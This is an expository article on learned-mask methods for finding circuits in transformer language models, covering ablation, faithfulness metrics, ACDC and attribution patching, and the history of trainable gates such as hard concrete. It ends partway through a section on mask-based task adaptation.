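# Learned Masks for Finding Circuits in Neural Networks

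## Circuits, ablation and the search problem

A neural network trained on text makes its predictions with millions or billions of numerical weights, and training doesn't show what any of them does. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out the algorithm a trained network runs. Researchers usually pick one narrow behaviour that a model performs reliably, such as ending a sentence with the right name, and look for a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to produce it. They found the first circuits in language models through slow manual experiments, and since 2023 several groups have tried to automate the search. One family of automatic methods attaches a trainable on/off switch, called a mask, to every part of the network and uses gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, to determine which switches stay on.

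### A transformer as a graph

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, which a stack of layers then modifies. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token separately. Each of these components adds its output to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns these scores into probabilities.

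Because the components only add, each one's input is a plain sum. If $y_0$ is the initial vector and $y_j$ the output of component $j$, then component $i$ computes

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j \text{ upstream of } i} y_j\Big).$$

Each earlier component contributes one term, and a researcher can test separately whether each term matters. The model's computational graph has a node for each component and an edge from $j$ to $i$ for each term. Edges can skip layers, so a head in the first layer has an edge to a head in the tenth, because its output is still in the sum when the tenth layer runs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this view of transformers.

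An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from its input. The query and key together set how much each token draws on each other token, and the value is the content that moves between them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) therefore splits each head into four nodes. The query, key and value nodes each have their own incoming edges, and the output node has the outgoing edges. A circuit can then include the edge from an early MLP to a head's query but leave out the edge from the same MLP to the head's value.

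Most of the methods are tested first on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. It has 32,491 edges, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). Of these, 31,320 lead into queries, keys and values, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the final output. Conmy and colleagues count 32,923, exactly three more per head, presumably because they include the links inside each head. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, and CodeLlama-13B, a code model with 13 billion parameters, has 3,872,820.

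### The search problem

Circuit discovery is then a minimisation problem, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write as

$$\arg\min_{C}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde x)}\big[D\big(p_G(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_C(y\mid x,\tilde x)\big)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad 1-\frac{|C|}{|G|}\ge c .$$

Here $G$ is the set of all edges and $C$ is the set of edges in the circuit. The two $p$'s are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to the next token, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. The input $x$ comes with a slightly altered copy $\tilde x$, which supplies replacement values for the missing edges. The constraint sets a minimum sparsity. With $c = 0.99$, the circuit may keep at most one edge in a hundred.

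There are too many possible circuits to test them all, so every practical method avoids enumerating them. Each of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small is either in the circuit or out of it, which gives $2^{32{,}491}$ candidates, a number with 9,781 digits. Even with the sparsity constraint, there are close to $10^{789}$ ways to choose 325 edges. Testing each edge alone and adding up the results doesn't work either, because the effect of removing an edge depends on which others remain.

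### What replaces a missing edge

Removing an edge is called ablating it, and the term it contributed to the sum must be replaced with something. The most studied task in the field uses sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The corrupted version changes the second "John" to a third name: "When John and Mary went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". This makes "John" and "Mary" about equally good answers.

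Suppose the edge under test carries the output of an early head into a later one. Zero ablation replaces that output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of such sentences. Interchange ablation runs the model on the Sally sentence, stores what the early head produced there, and feeds that to the later head while everything else runs on the John sentence. (A fourth option, optimal ablation, trains a constant to serve as the replacement.)

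The usual argument for interchange ablation is that a vector of zeros, and often an average too, is something the later head would never receive in normal operation, so the model may break even when the edge carried nothing of interest. Hanna and colleagues accept this argument against zero ablation but think mean ablation is a reasonable substitute in practice. Interchange ablation also tests less of the model's computation. The two sentences share their grammar, their setting and their first two names, so replacing an edge's value with its value on the twin removes only the information about who is giving the drink. The circuit can therefore leave out components that handle the shared part without penalty, even though the model needs them to finish the sentence. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the altered input largely defines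 the task.

The choice of ablation changes results a lot. Conmy and colleagues compared the edges their algorithm selected with those of circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the John-and-Mary task, the score was 0.869 with interchange ablation and 0.539 with zero ablation. On a tiny transformer compiled from a known list-reversing program, interchange ablation scored 0.200 and zero ablation scored 1. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-derived circuits are uncertain, but the compiled one is not. No ablation scored best on every task.

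### Measuring the distance

Two measures of how well a circuit does its job recur throughout the literature. The logit difference is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for one chosen wrong answer. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so only those two words enter into it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution over next words:

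$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

where $P$ comes from the full model and $Q$ from the circuit. It is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise. Here are invented numbers for a model and three circuits, with all words other than the two names lumped together as if they were one.

| | "Mary" | "John" | Other | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
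| Full model | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.08 | 0 |
| Circuit A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Circuit B | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 2.08 | 0.31 |
| Circuit C | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 3.81 | 0.09 |

For circuit A the sum is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.3) + 0 \approx 0.23 - 0.11 = 0.12$. Circuit B matches the model's logit difference perfectly but puts nearly half its probability on words that are unlikely under the model, and only the KL divergence reflects this. Circuit C does the task better than the model does. That makes it preferable if the goal is to pick the right name, but it is a concern if the goal is to explain the model, because the circuit is probably missing a component that hurts the model's performance.

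In real models, small subgraphs can have a higher logit difference than the full model. On the John-and-Mary task, GPT-2 small has a logit difference of 4.11, and the hand-made circuit has a logit difference of 3.24 and a KL divergence of 0.44. But when Conmy and colleagues set their algorithms to maximise logit difference, some small subgraphs went above 15. They recommend KL divergence for that reason, and because it doesn't require choosing a wrong answer to compare with the right one. For comparison, a circuit that guesses evenly between two names when the model is sure of one has a KL divergence of 0.69. Many papers also rescale a task score such as the logit difference so that 1 is the model's score on the clean input and 0 is its score on the corrupted input.

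### Three recurring tasks

The John-and-Mary task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced it by hand to 26 attention heads in seven classes, including "name-mover heads", which are responsible for the right answer, and "S-inhibition heads", which suppress the wrong one. *MIB* reports that GPT-2 small gets 92% accuracy on the task, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured 79.7% on a different set of prompts.

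The greater-than task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). The model is given a prompt like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue it with two digits above 32. The score is the total probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones. In the corrupted version, the start year ends in 01, so almost any two-digit ending is valid. Much of GPT-2 small's performance comes from its last MLP blocks, which raise the probability of later years.

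In the gendered pronoun task, the prompt is something like "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" and the model should predict "he". The corrupted prompt begins with "That person" instead of a name. Conmy and colleagues describe a circuit for this task in which the MLP blocks matter more than they do in IOI, and information about the name passes through the word "is" before reaching the end of the prompt.

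All three tasks have short prompts, answers that can be scored from a single prediction, and an earlier circuit to compare with. They are also easy by current standards, so success on them is weak evidence about more complex behaviour.

### Searching greedily, and estimating with gradients

Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), proposed by Conmy and colleagues, starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it ablates the incoming edges one at a time, running the model each time to measure how much the KL divergence from the original model increases. If the increase is below a threshold $\tau$, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise it restores it. A larger $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. On the greater-than task, one run kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had found all 68. ACDC needs at least one model run per edge, which is tolerable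 for GPT-2 small (minutes to hours) but impractical for a model with millions of edges.

ACDC is greedy, so its result also depends on the order in which it visits edges. Conmy and colleagues show this with a toy network in which an MLP computes a logical OR of two inputs, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x-y)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With $x=y=1$ the output is 1. Ablating $x$ to zero leaves the output at 1, so ACDC discards $x$. Ablating $y$ then changes the output to 0, so ACDC keeps $y$. The resulting circuit reproduces the behaviour but omits half the mechanism. Better search would not fix this, because the circuit with one input is equally accurate and smaller, so the minimisation problem favours it. The circuit lacks completeness, which requires it to contain everything the model uses.

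Edge attribution patching (EAP) gives up testing edges and estimates the effects instead. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, run the model once on the clean input and once on the corrupted one, then make a single backward pass to get gradients. For an edge from $u$ to $v$ the score is

$$(\tilde y_u - y_u)^\top \nabla_v L ,$$

the change that ablation would make to the edge's value, multiplied by the slope of the loss $L$ with respect to $v$'s input. The method ranks all edges by the size of this score and keeps the top $k$. It agreed with the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, which is odd given how rough the estimate is: in a small four-layer model the scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects of ablation. One restriction is severe. The KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when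 nothing has been ablated, so its slope there is zero too and every edge scores nothing. EAP has to use a task score such as the logit difference.

A flat slope also causes trouble in the OR gate at $x=y=1$, where a small change in either input does nothing. EAP gives both inputs a score of zero and drops the whole mechanism. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), introduced by Hanna and colleagues in 2024, averages the slope over several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs, five in their experiments. On the OR gate, with zeros as the corrupted values, two of the five points fall where the slope is 1, so each input scores 0.4 and EAP-IG keeps both. Blending also makes KL divergence usable. In tests on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. On subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" … "are"), EAP found no working circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges.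 Neither method did well on IOI when scored by logit difference. Both levelled off at about 0.6 of the model's performance, while circuits from true one-at-a-time ablation passed 0.8. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to the approximation.

### One trainable number per edge

A learned mask keeps the minimisation problem and relaxes it. The weights of the model stay frozen. Each edge $e$ from $u$ to $v$ gets one new number $m_e$ between 0 and 1, and the input to node $v$ becomes

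$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} m_e\, y_u + (1-m_e)\,\tilde y_u .$$

An edge carries its clean value when its mask is 1, its ablated value when the mask is 0, and a blend of the two in between. Weights, neurons and heads can be masked in the same way. Training adjusts all the masks together to keep the divergence from the full model low, while a penalty on the number of open masks pushes them towards zero. After training, a threshold sets each mask to 0 or 1.

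Differentiating the loss with respect to $m_e$ gives $(y_u-\tilde y_u)^\top\nabla_v L$, which is the EAP score with its sign reversed. When all masks are 1, the first step of mask training therefore computes the same numbers as EAP. If the loss is a KL divergence, these numbers are all zero, and only the penalty changes the masks at first. Later steps recompute the derivatives with many edges already partly closed, so an edge can become more important once its backup is gone. Bhaskar and colleagues used 3,000 steps in their GPT-2 experiments, and the number of steps need not grow with the number of edges.

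The OR gate shows a remaining problem. If both masks start at 1 and the penalty is proportional to their sum, they fall together until each reaches 0.5. They stop there because $x$ and $y$ now add up to exactly 1, so the output is still perfect but any further drop would damage it. The penalty is the same as it would be with one edge fully open and the other shut, but a circuit must either include an edge or leave it out. Rounding both masks up keeps two edges when the penalty counted only one, and rounding both down destroys the behaviour. Training needs gates that can move gradually and still finish at exactly 0 or 1, which is the purpose of the random gates known as hard concrete.

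## 2013 to 2018: making an on/off gate trainable

Gradient descent changes a trainable number according to how a very small change in it affects the loss. A strict on/off gate is 1 when its trainable number $\theta$ is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Moving $\theta$ from 1.30 to 1.31 leaves the gate at 1 and the loss unchanged, so the slope is zero. This is true everywhere except at $\theta=0$, where the gate jumps and its slope is infinite. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) described this problem and compared several ways around it. The paper used gates to save computation. A small side network switched off most of a larger layer, with a different selection for every input. A circuit mask keeps one setting for all inputs, but training it runs into the same problem.

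### Random gates and unbiased estimates

One way to get a slope is to make the gate random. Let it be 1 with probability $\pi=\sigma(\theta)$, where the sigmoid $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If $L(1)$ and $L(0)$ are the losses with the gate open and shut, the average loss is $\pi L(1)+(1-\pi)L(0)$. This is smooth in $\theta$, and its derivative is

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\big(L(1)-L(0)\big).$$

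Computing the derivative exactly would mean running the network with the gate open and again with it shut, and averaging over all the settings of the other gates. Bengio and colleagues show that a single run is enough to estimate it. The quantity $(z-\pi)L$, where $z$ is the gate's sampled value and $L$ is the resulting loss, equals $(1-\pi)L(1)$ with probability $\pi$ and $-\pi L(0)$ otherwise. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is the derivative above, so the estimator is unbiased. It is a special case of REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm.

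The difficulty is variance, the spread of single estimates around their average. For example, if the loss is $(z-0.6)^2$, it is 0.36 with the gate shut and 0.16 with it open. Open is better, although the loss would be lowest at 0.6, which a finished circuit can't use because its gates must be fully open or shut. At $\theta=0$ the true slope is $0.25\times(0.16-0.36)=-0.05$. A run with the gate open gives an estimate of $+0.08$, and a run with it shut gives $-0.18$. The gate is equally likely to be open or shut, so on average half of the estimates have the wrong sign.

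Subtracting a constant from the loss before multiplying leaves the average unchanged and can reduce the spread. Bengio and colleagues derive the best constant, which here is 0.26. With it, both runs give exactly $-0.05$. The constant removes all of the spread only because there is one gate. A network with thousands of gates still produces one loss per run, so each gate's estimate also varies with what the other gates did. In the 2013 experiments, the unbiased estimator needed a learning rate 100 times smaller for the gating network than for the rest.

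### The straight-through estimator

Bengio and colleagues credit a much simpler method to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The forward pass uses the hard 0/1 gate. The backward pass treats the threshold as if it were the identity function and copies the gradient across it:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}\approx\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}.$$

They named this the straight-through estimator. It requires no computation beyond ordinary backpropagation, and at every training step the network runs as an actual subnetwork, with each gate set to 0 or 1.

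The estimator is biased because the slope of the loss at the gate's current value differs from the change in loss between shut and open. Bengio and colleagues say that it still has the right sign for a single layer, but that this isn't guaranteed for deeper networks. Even for one gate, the sign can be wrong. The slope of $(z-0.6)^2$ is $+0.8$ at $z=1$ and $-1.2$ at $z=0$, so if the gate is open with probability $\pi$, the average straight-through gradient is $2\pi-1.2$. Once the gate is open more than 60% of the time, this is positive and gradient descent starts to close the gate, although the loss is lower with it open. This can happen when the loss has its minimum between shut and open, but not when it only rises or only falls as the gate opens.

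Bengio and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits in which about 10% of 2,000 hidden units were on for each image. The straight-through estimator had the lowest test error, 1.39%, compared with 1.89% for the unbiased estimator and 1.60% for a rectifier gate without noise. Multiplying the copied gradient by the sigmoid's derivative, $\pi(1-\pi)$, gave worse results.

Circuit researchers still use the method. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, look for the parts of language models behind safety-related behaviour, and write the gate as

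$$m+\mathrm{sg}(\hat m-m),\qquad m=\sigma(\theta),\qquad \hat m=1 \text{ if } m>0.5,\text{ else } 0.$$

The operator $\mathrm{sg}$ passes its argument forward unchanged but has a derivative of zero. In the forward pass the two $m$'s cancel, leaving the binary $\hat m$, and in the backward pass only the first $m$ has a gradient. They chose this because rounding a soft mask after training gives a different mask from the one that was optimised. Their gate has no noise, and unlike the version that worked best in 2013, it keeps the sigmoid's derivative. This derivative is only 0.0066 at $\theta=5$, so a gate that starts there, almost fully open, changes slowly at first.

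### Noise and a temperature

In November 2016 two groups independently published another answer. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, and Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from a particular way of sampling a binary gate. Draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, compute the noise $\ell=\log u-\log(1-u)$, and set the gate to 1 if $\theta+\ell>0$. That happens when $u>\sigma(-\theta)$, which has probability $1-\sigma(-\theta)=\sigma(\theta)$, as it should. All the randomness now comes from $u$, which doesn't depend on $\theta$. The step function at the end is the only thing that blocks the gradient, so they replace it with a sigmoid:

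$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell+\theta}{\beta}\right),\qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial\theta}=\frac{s(1-s)}{\beta}.$$

The positive number $\beta$ is the temperature. As it approaches zero, the sigmoid approaches the step. Maddison and colleagues call the distribution of $s$ the binary concrete distribution (from "continuous" and "discrete"). Others call it the Gumbel-sigmoid because the difference of two Gumbel variables has the same distribution as $\ell$. At any temperature, rounding $s$ at 0.5 gives 1 with probability $\sigma(\theta)$.

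The temperature $\beta$ affects whether a gate can stay near a value like the 0.6 in the example. At $\beta=1$ and $\theta=0$, $s$ equals $u$, so every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Samples cluster near 0 and 1 at lower temperatures and can cluster in the middle at higher ones. A gate whose samples cluster near 0.6 could reach a lower loss than any on/off gate, but the gain would disappear on rounding. Maddison and colleagues call this loss of performance an integrality gap. They show that a binary concrete variable with a temperature of 1 or less never has a peak between 0 and 1. With Gaussian noise, the gate's density falls to zero at both ends at any temperature, so it always has a peak in between.

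The drawback of low temperatures is that the gradients vary more from one sample to the next. In one experiment, Jang and colleagues started with a high temperature and lowered it to a minimum of 0.5, but in another they found a fixed temperature of 1 good enough. Maddison and colleagues kept the temperature fixed throughout.

The concrete gate gives an unbiased estimate of the relaxed loss's gradient but a biased estimate of the binary loss's gradient. Maddison and colleagues see the unbiased estimate as an advantage over straight-through estimators, which nobody had shown to be the gradient of any loss. Jang and colleagues combined the two ideas in their straight-through Gumbel estimator, which rounds the sample in the forward pass and uses the derivative of the soft sample in the backward pass.

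The plain concrete gate is also a poor fit for circuits because its value, a sigmoid of a finite number, is never exactly 0 or 1. A component that training has "removed" therefore still contributes a little of its clean output.

### The hard concrete gate

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, wanted exact zeros because they were pruning networks during training. Their starting point is the $L_0$ norm, which counts the weights that are not zero. The familiar $L_1$ penalty adds up the sizes of the weights and therefore shrinks the ones that remain, whereas an $L_0$ penalty is the same for a large weight and a small one. They attach a random gate $z_j$ to each weight $w_j$ and minimise

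$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(w\odot z)\big]+\lambda\sum_j P(z_j\neq 0),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its gate and $\lambda$ sets the price of an open gate. (They also derive this objective from Bayesian statistics, with $\lambda$ as a fixed amount of information that each open gate may hold about the data.) Pruning needs a gate that is often exactly zero, has a gradient, and has a computable probability of being non-zero.

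The hard concrete gate meets all of these requirements. It takes the concrete sample, stretches it a little beyond the interval from 0 to 1, and clamps whatever sticks out:

$$u\sim\text{Uniform}(0,1),\qquad s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u-\log(1-u)+\theta}{\beta}\right),$$
$$\bar s=s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma,\qquad z=\min(1,\max(0,\bar s)).$$

Louizos and colleagues write the location $\theta$ as $\log\alpha$ and set $\gamma=-0.1$, $\zeta=1.1$ and $\beta=2/3$. If $\theta=0$ and the draw is $u=0.2$, the odds are $0.2/0.8=1/4$. Dividing their logarithm by $2/3$ raises the odds to the power 1.5, which gives $1/8$, so $s=1/9\approx0.111$. The gate is the stretched value, $1.2\times0.111-0.1=0.033$. With $u=0.1$, the same steps give $s=1/28$ and a stretched value of $-0.057$, which the clamp sets to exactly 0.

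The probability of a non-zero gate follows by undoing the steps one at a time. The gate is non-zero when $\bar s>0$, that is, when $s>-\gamma/(\zeta-\gamma)$, or $1/12$ with the usual constants. Applying the inverse of the sigmoid to both sides, this becomes

$$\frac{\ell+\theta}{\beta}>\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \ell>\beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}-\theta .$$

The noise $\ell$ exceeds any number $x$ with probability $\sigma(-x)$, so

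$$P(z\neq0)=\sigma\!\left(\theta-\beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right).$$

This is the $L_0$ penalty for one gate, and it can be computed without sampling. With the usual constants, $\beta\log(-\gamma/\zeta)=-\tfrac23\ln 11\approx-1.599$, so the penalty is $\sigma(\theta+1.599)$. The gate equals 1 when $s$ reaches $11/12$, and the same argument gives $P(z=1)=\sigma(\theta-1.599)$.

After training, the gate should no longer be random. Louizos and colleagues use the noise-free version

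$$\hat z=\min\big(1,\max(0,\;\sigma(\theta)(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma)\big).$$

The values for a few locations are:

| Location $\theta$ | Gate exactly 0 | In between | Gate exactly 1 | Penalty $P(z\neq0)$ | Noise-free gate $\hat z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.802 | 0.188 | 0.010 | 0.198 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.599 | 0.374 | 0.027 | 0.401 | 0.043 |
| 0 | 0.168 | 0.664 | 0.168 | 0.832 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.188 | 0.802 | 0.990 | 1 |

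At location 0, for instance, the penalty is $\sigma(1.599)=0.832$, so the gate is exactly 0 with probability 0.168. At location −3, the penalty is $\sigma(-1.401)=0.198$, and the noise-free gate is $1.2\times0.047-0.1=-0.043$, which the clamp raises to 0.

In the noisy gate above, the temperature divides the location as well as the noise. Louizos and colleagues write it this way, as do *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021), which applies the gate to a frozen language model. But the noise-free gate of Louizos and colleagues uses $\sigma(\theta)$, without the division. Setting $u=1/2$ in their own sampling formula, which makes the noise zero, would give $\sigma(\theta/\beta)$. The table follows their published formulas, so the first four columns of numbers use the division and the last does not.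 If a formula leaves the location undivided in the noisy gate too, a location of −4.5 in that formula is equivalent to −3 here.

The difference affects which components end up in a circuit. The published noise-free gate reaches 0 at $\theta=-\ln 11\approx-2.40$, and the divided version reaches 0 at about −1.60. At $\theta=-2$, the published gate is still open at 4% of full strength, while the divided one is shut. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a component only if $\theta>\beta\log(-\gamma/\zeta)$, which is also about −1.6. At that threshold a gate is non-zero in half of its training samples, so the rule keeps components whose gates were on more often than off.

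Maddison and colleagues recommended a temperature of 2/3 as a starting point because it was the best single value across random variables with two, four and eight possible values, in small models of images. Louizos and colleagues adopted it for pruning, with a stretch to −0.1 and 1.1. Haider and colleagues use 0.66 and the same stretch for circuits in GPT-2. Louizos and colleagues say that any other distribution would work if one can compute how much of it lies below 0 and above 1. They preferred the concrete distribution because most of its mass is near the two ends, which a single-peaked distribution such as the Gaussian can't match.

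### What the noise does for a mask

Without noise, the two masks on the OR gate's inputs settle at 0.5 each. Hard concrete gates discourage that compromise. If both locations are 0, each gate averages 0.5, but the penalty depends on each gate's chance of being non-zero, not on its size, so the total is 1.66. The two gates also vary independently, and their sum falls short of 1 in 47% of samples, which damages the output. With one location at 3 and the other at −3, the penalty is 1.19 and the sum falls short in only 18% of samples. Training therefore favors opening one gate and shutting the other. Which one stays open depends on chance, and the circuit still omits half of the mechanism.

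The clamp also cuts off the gradient when a sample lands on exactly 0 or 1. A small change in $\theta$ then doesn't alter the gate, so the task loss has no effect on that gate at that step. At a location of 3 or −3, only 19% of samples have a gradient. Louizos and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because networks built from rectified units, which also output exact zeros, train well.

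A gate that training has pushed far down is harder to recover, though. At $\theta=-6$ it is non-zero in about one sample in eighty. Bengio and colleagues had worried about a similar effect in noisy rectified units, where a unit that is nearly always off gets few signals to turn on again and can stay off for a long time. The penalty, in turn, has little effect on gates with high $\theta$. Its slope is $\lambda P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability that the gate is non-zero, and $P(1-P)$ is at most 0.25 and only 0.01 at $\theta=3$. If every gate starts wide open, the penalty does little until the task loss has moved some of them.

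The gate also does not guarantee a value of exactly 0 or 1. Its noise-free value lies strictly between them for every location from −2.40 to 2.40, and gates that stall in that range became a separate research problem in 2024.

Louizos and colleagues trained the weights and the gates together, so their results concern compression and don't test whether a gate can find an existing mechanism. They sampled the gates once per batch of data. In most experiments, one gate covered all the weights leaving a neuron, just as one mask can cover a whole attention head. The penalty for a shared gate is its probability of being non-zero times the number of weights it covers.

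Because the penalty on each gate grew with the number of weights it covered, a single value of $\lambda$ pruned the layers of a digit classifier unevenly. The network had 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 units. Training cut the inputs to 219 and the first hidden layer to 214 but left all 100 units of the last one, where each gate covered few weights, and the error was 1.4%. With a separate $\lambda$ for each layer, the network shrank to 266, 88 and 33 units with an error of 1.8%, in line with earlier pruning methods. On the CIFAR-10 image benchmark, a much larger network with these gates had an error of 3.83%, against 3.89% for the same network with ordinary dropout (random switching-off of units during training). That difference is too small to mean much, but the gates did not increase the error.

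### Sharpening a sigmoid instead

The noise is not essential. *Continuous sparsification*, from *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification* (2019), uses a plain sigmoid and makes it steeper during training. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork which could have been trained alone to do as well. The usual way to find one alternates between training and pruning, and continuous sparsification removes weights gradually in the course of training. *Analyzing Lottery Ticket Hypothesis from PAC-Bayesian Theory Perspective* (2022) gives the objective, with the sharpness written here as $k$, as

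$$\min_{w,\theta}\;\lim_{k\to\infty}\;L\big(\sigma(k\theta)\odot w\big)+\eta\,\|\sigma(k\theta)\|_1 ,$$

where $\eta$ plays the role of $\lambda$. The penalty is an $L_1$ norm, but on the gates and not on the weights. In the limit every gate with $\theta>0$ is 1 and every gate with $\theta<0$ is 0, so the sum becomes a count and the penalty turns into $L_0$.

A gate with $\theta=0.3$ has the value 0.57 at $k=1$, 0.95 at $k=10$ and almost exactly 1 at $k=100$. Its slope with respect to $\theta$ at those three values of $k$ is 0.24, 0.45 and about $10^{-11}$. At $k=100$ the gate is effectively binary but also frozen, so a wrong decision at $k=10$ will probably stay wrong.

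The method has no sampling noise, so runs with the same data and starting values give the same mask. It also lacks the pressure that noise provides. In the OR example, two gates with equal starting values receive equal gradients at every step, so they must end up both open or both shut. With the loss $(z-0.6)^2$, the gate can stay at 0.6 while $k$ rises from 1 to 100 if $\theta$ shrinks from 0.405 to 0.004. A single update of 0.05 to $\theta$ then moves the gate almost to 1 or 0, and which one may depend on the direction of the last few steps.

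### Choosing between them

| Method | Gate value during training | Bias for the 0/1 problem | Variance of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Exactly 0 or 1 | None | High, and it grows with the number of gates |
| Straight-through | Exactly 0 or 1 | Yes, and the sign can be wrong | Moderate; none from sampling if the gate has no noise |
| Concrete (Gumbel-sigmoid) | Always strictly between 0 and 1 | Yes; unbiased for the relaxed loss | Low at high temperature, higher as it falls |
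| Straight-through Gumbel | Exactly 0 or 1 | Yes | Depends on the temperature |
| Hard concrete | Exactly 0 or 1 in some samples, between them in others | Yes; unbiased for the relaxed loss | As for concrete, with many gradients exactly zero |
| Continuous sparsification | Soft early on, nearly binary at the end | Yes, but it shrinks as the sigmoid sharpens | None from sampling |

The early experiments don't show which method is best. Jang and colleagues trained a generative model of handwritten digits with 200 binary hidden units, and rounded the units at test time for every method. The loss was 105.0 with the soft Gumbel gate, 111.5 with its straight-through version, 112.2 with REINFORCE and 116.0 with the plain straight-through estimator. On a second task, completing the bottom half of a digit from the top, both Gumbel versions and the plain straight-through estimator had losses between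 58.5 and 59.3, while REINFORCE had a loss of 72.0. REINFORCE also improves a great deal with better baselines. Maddison and colleagues compared their concrete gate with a version of REINFORCE that subtracts the average loss of other samples. This version did better than the concrete gate on linear models but generally worse on non-linear ones.

These comparisons used small image models with a few hundred random units, whose probabilities depended on the input. A circuit mask for GPT-2 small has about 32,000 gates, one per edge, and their probabilities are the same for every input. With soft gates, the task loss can be low because thousands of nearly closed edges each contribute a little. The hard concrete gate and the straight-through estimator both prevent this for the edges that are off in a given sample, because they set those gates to exactly zero during training.

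## 2018 to 2020: masks that teach a frozen network a new task

The hard concrete gate came from work on compression, where researchers trained the weights and gates together. They first trained gates alone, on a network with fixed weights, to save storage. A program that recognises birds, cars and paintings would ordinarily need three copies of a large image classifier, each fine-tuned (its weights adjusted) for one task. With masks, it needs one copy and three lists of weights to switch off.

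Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018), in *Piggyback*, started from VGG-16, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They gave each frozen weight $w_{ji}$ a trainable score and switched the weight off when its score fell below 0.005. The backward pass used the straight-through estimator, so each score changed according to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{ji}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_j}\,w_{ji}\,x_i ,$$

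where $x_i$ is the input that the weight multiplies and $y_j$ is the output it feeds. This gradient is proportional to the frozen weight, so scores in layers with small weights would move slowly. Adam, an optimiser that rescales the steps for each parameter, took care of that. All scores started at 0.01, which left the network intact at first. Starting with a random half of the weights off did not work well.

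The objective contained only the error on the new task and no penalty on open gates. Mallya and colleagues also trained a new output layer in the ordinary way. These are the error rates in per cent, with the share of weights that each mask switched off:

| New task | Only the output layer trained | Mask | Fine-tuned copy | Weights off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 36.5 | 21.0 | 21.3 | 14% |
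| Car models | 54.7 | 11.9 | 12.5 | 17% |
| Flowers | 20.0 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 5% |
| Painters | 49.5 | 29.9 | 29.8 | 34% |
| Sketches | 58.5 | 22.7 | 23.5 | 27% |

A mask takes up one bit per weight, about 3% of the network's size. The original classifier and the five masks took up 621 MB, compared with 3,222 MB for six separate networks. The gap in error between masks and fine-tuning was larger on deeper networks. On ResNet-50, the error for painters was 28.7% with a mask and 24.4% with fine-tuning. Training the normalisation layers' parameters along with the mask reduced its error to 25.9%.

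These masks are very different from circuits. They keep between 66% and 95% of the weights and remove the ones that interfere with the new task.

### Masking instead of fine-tuning

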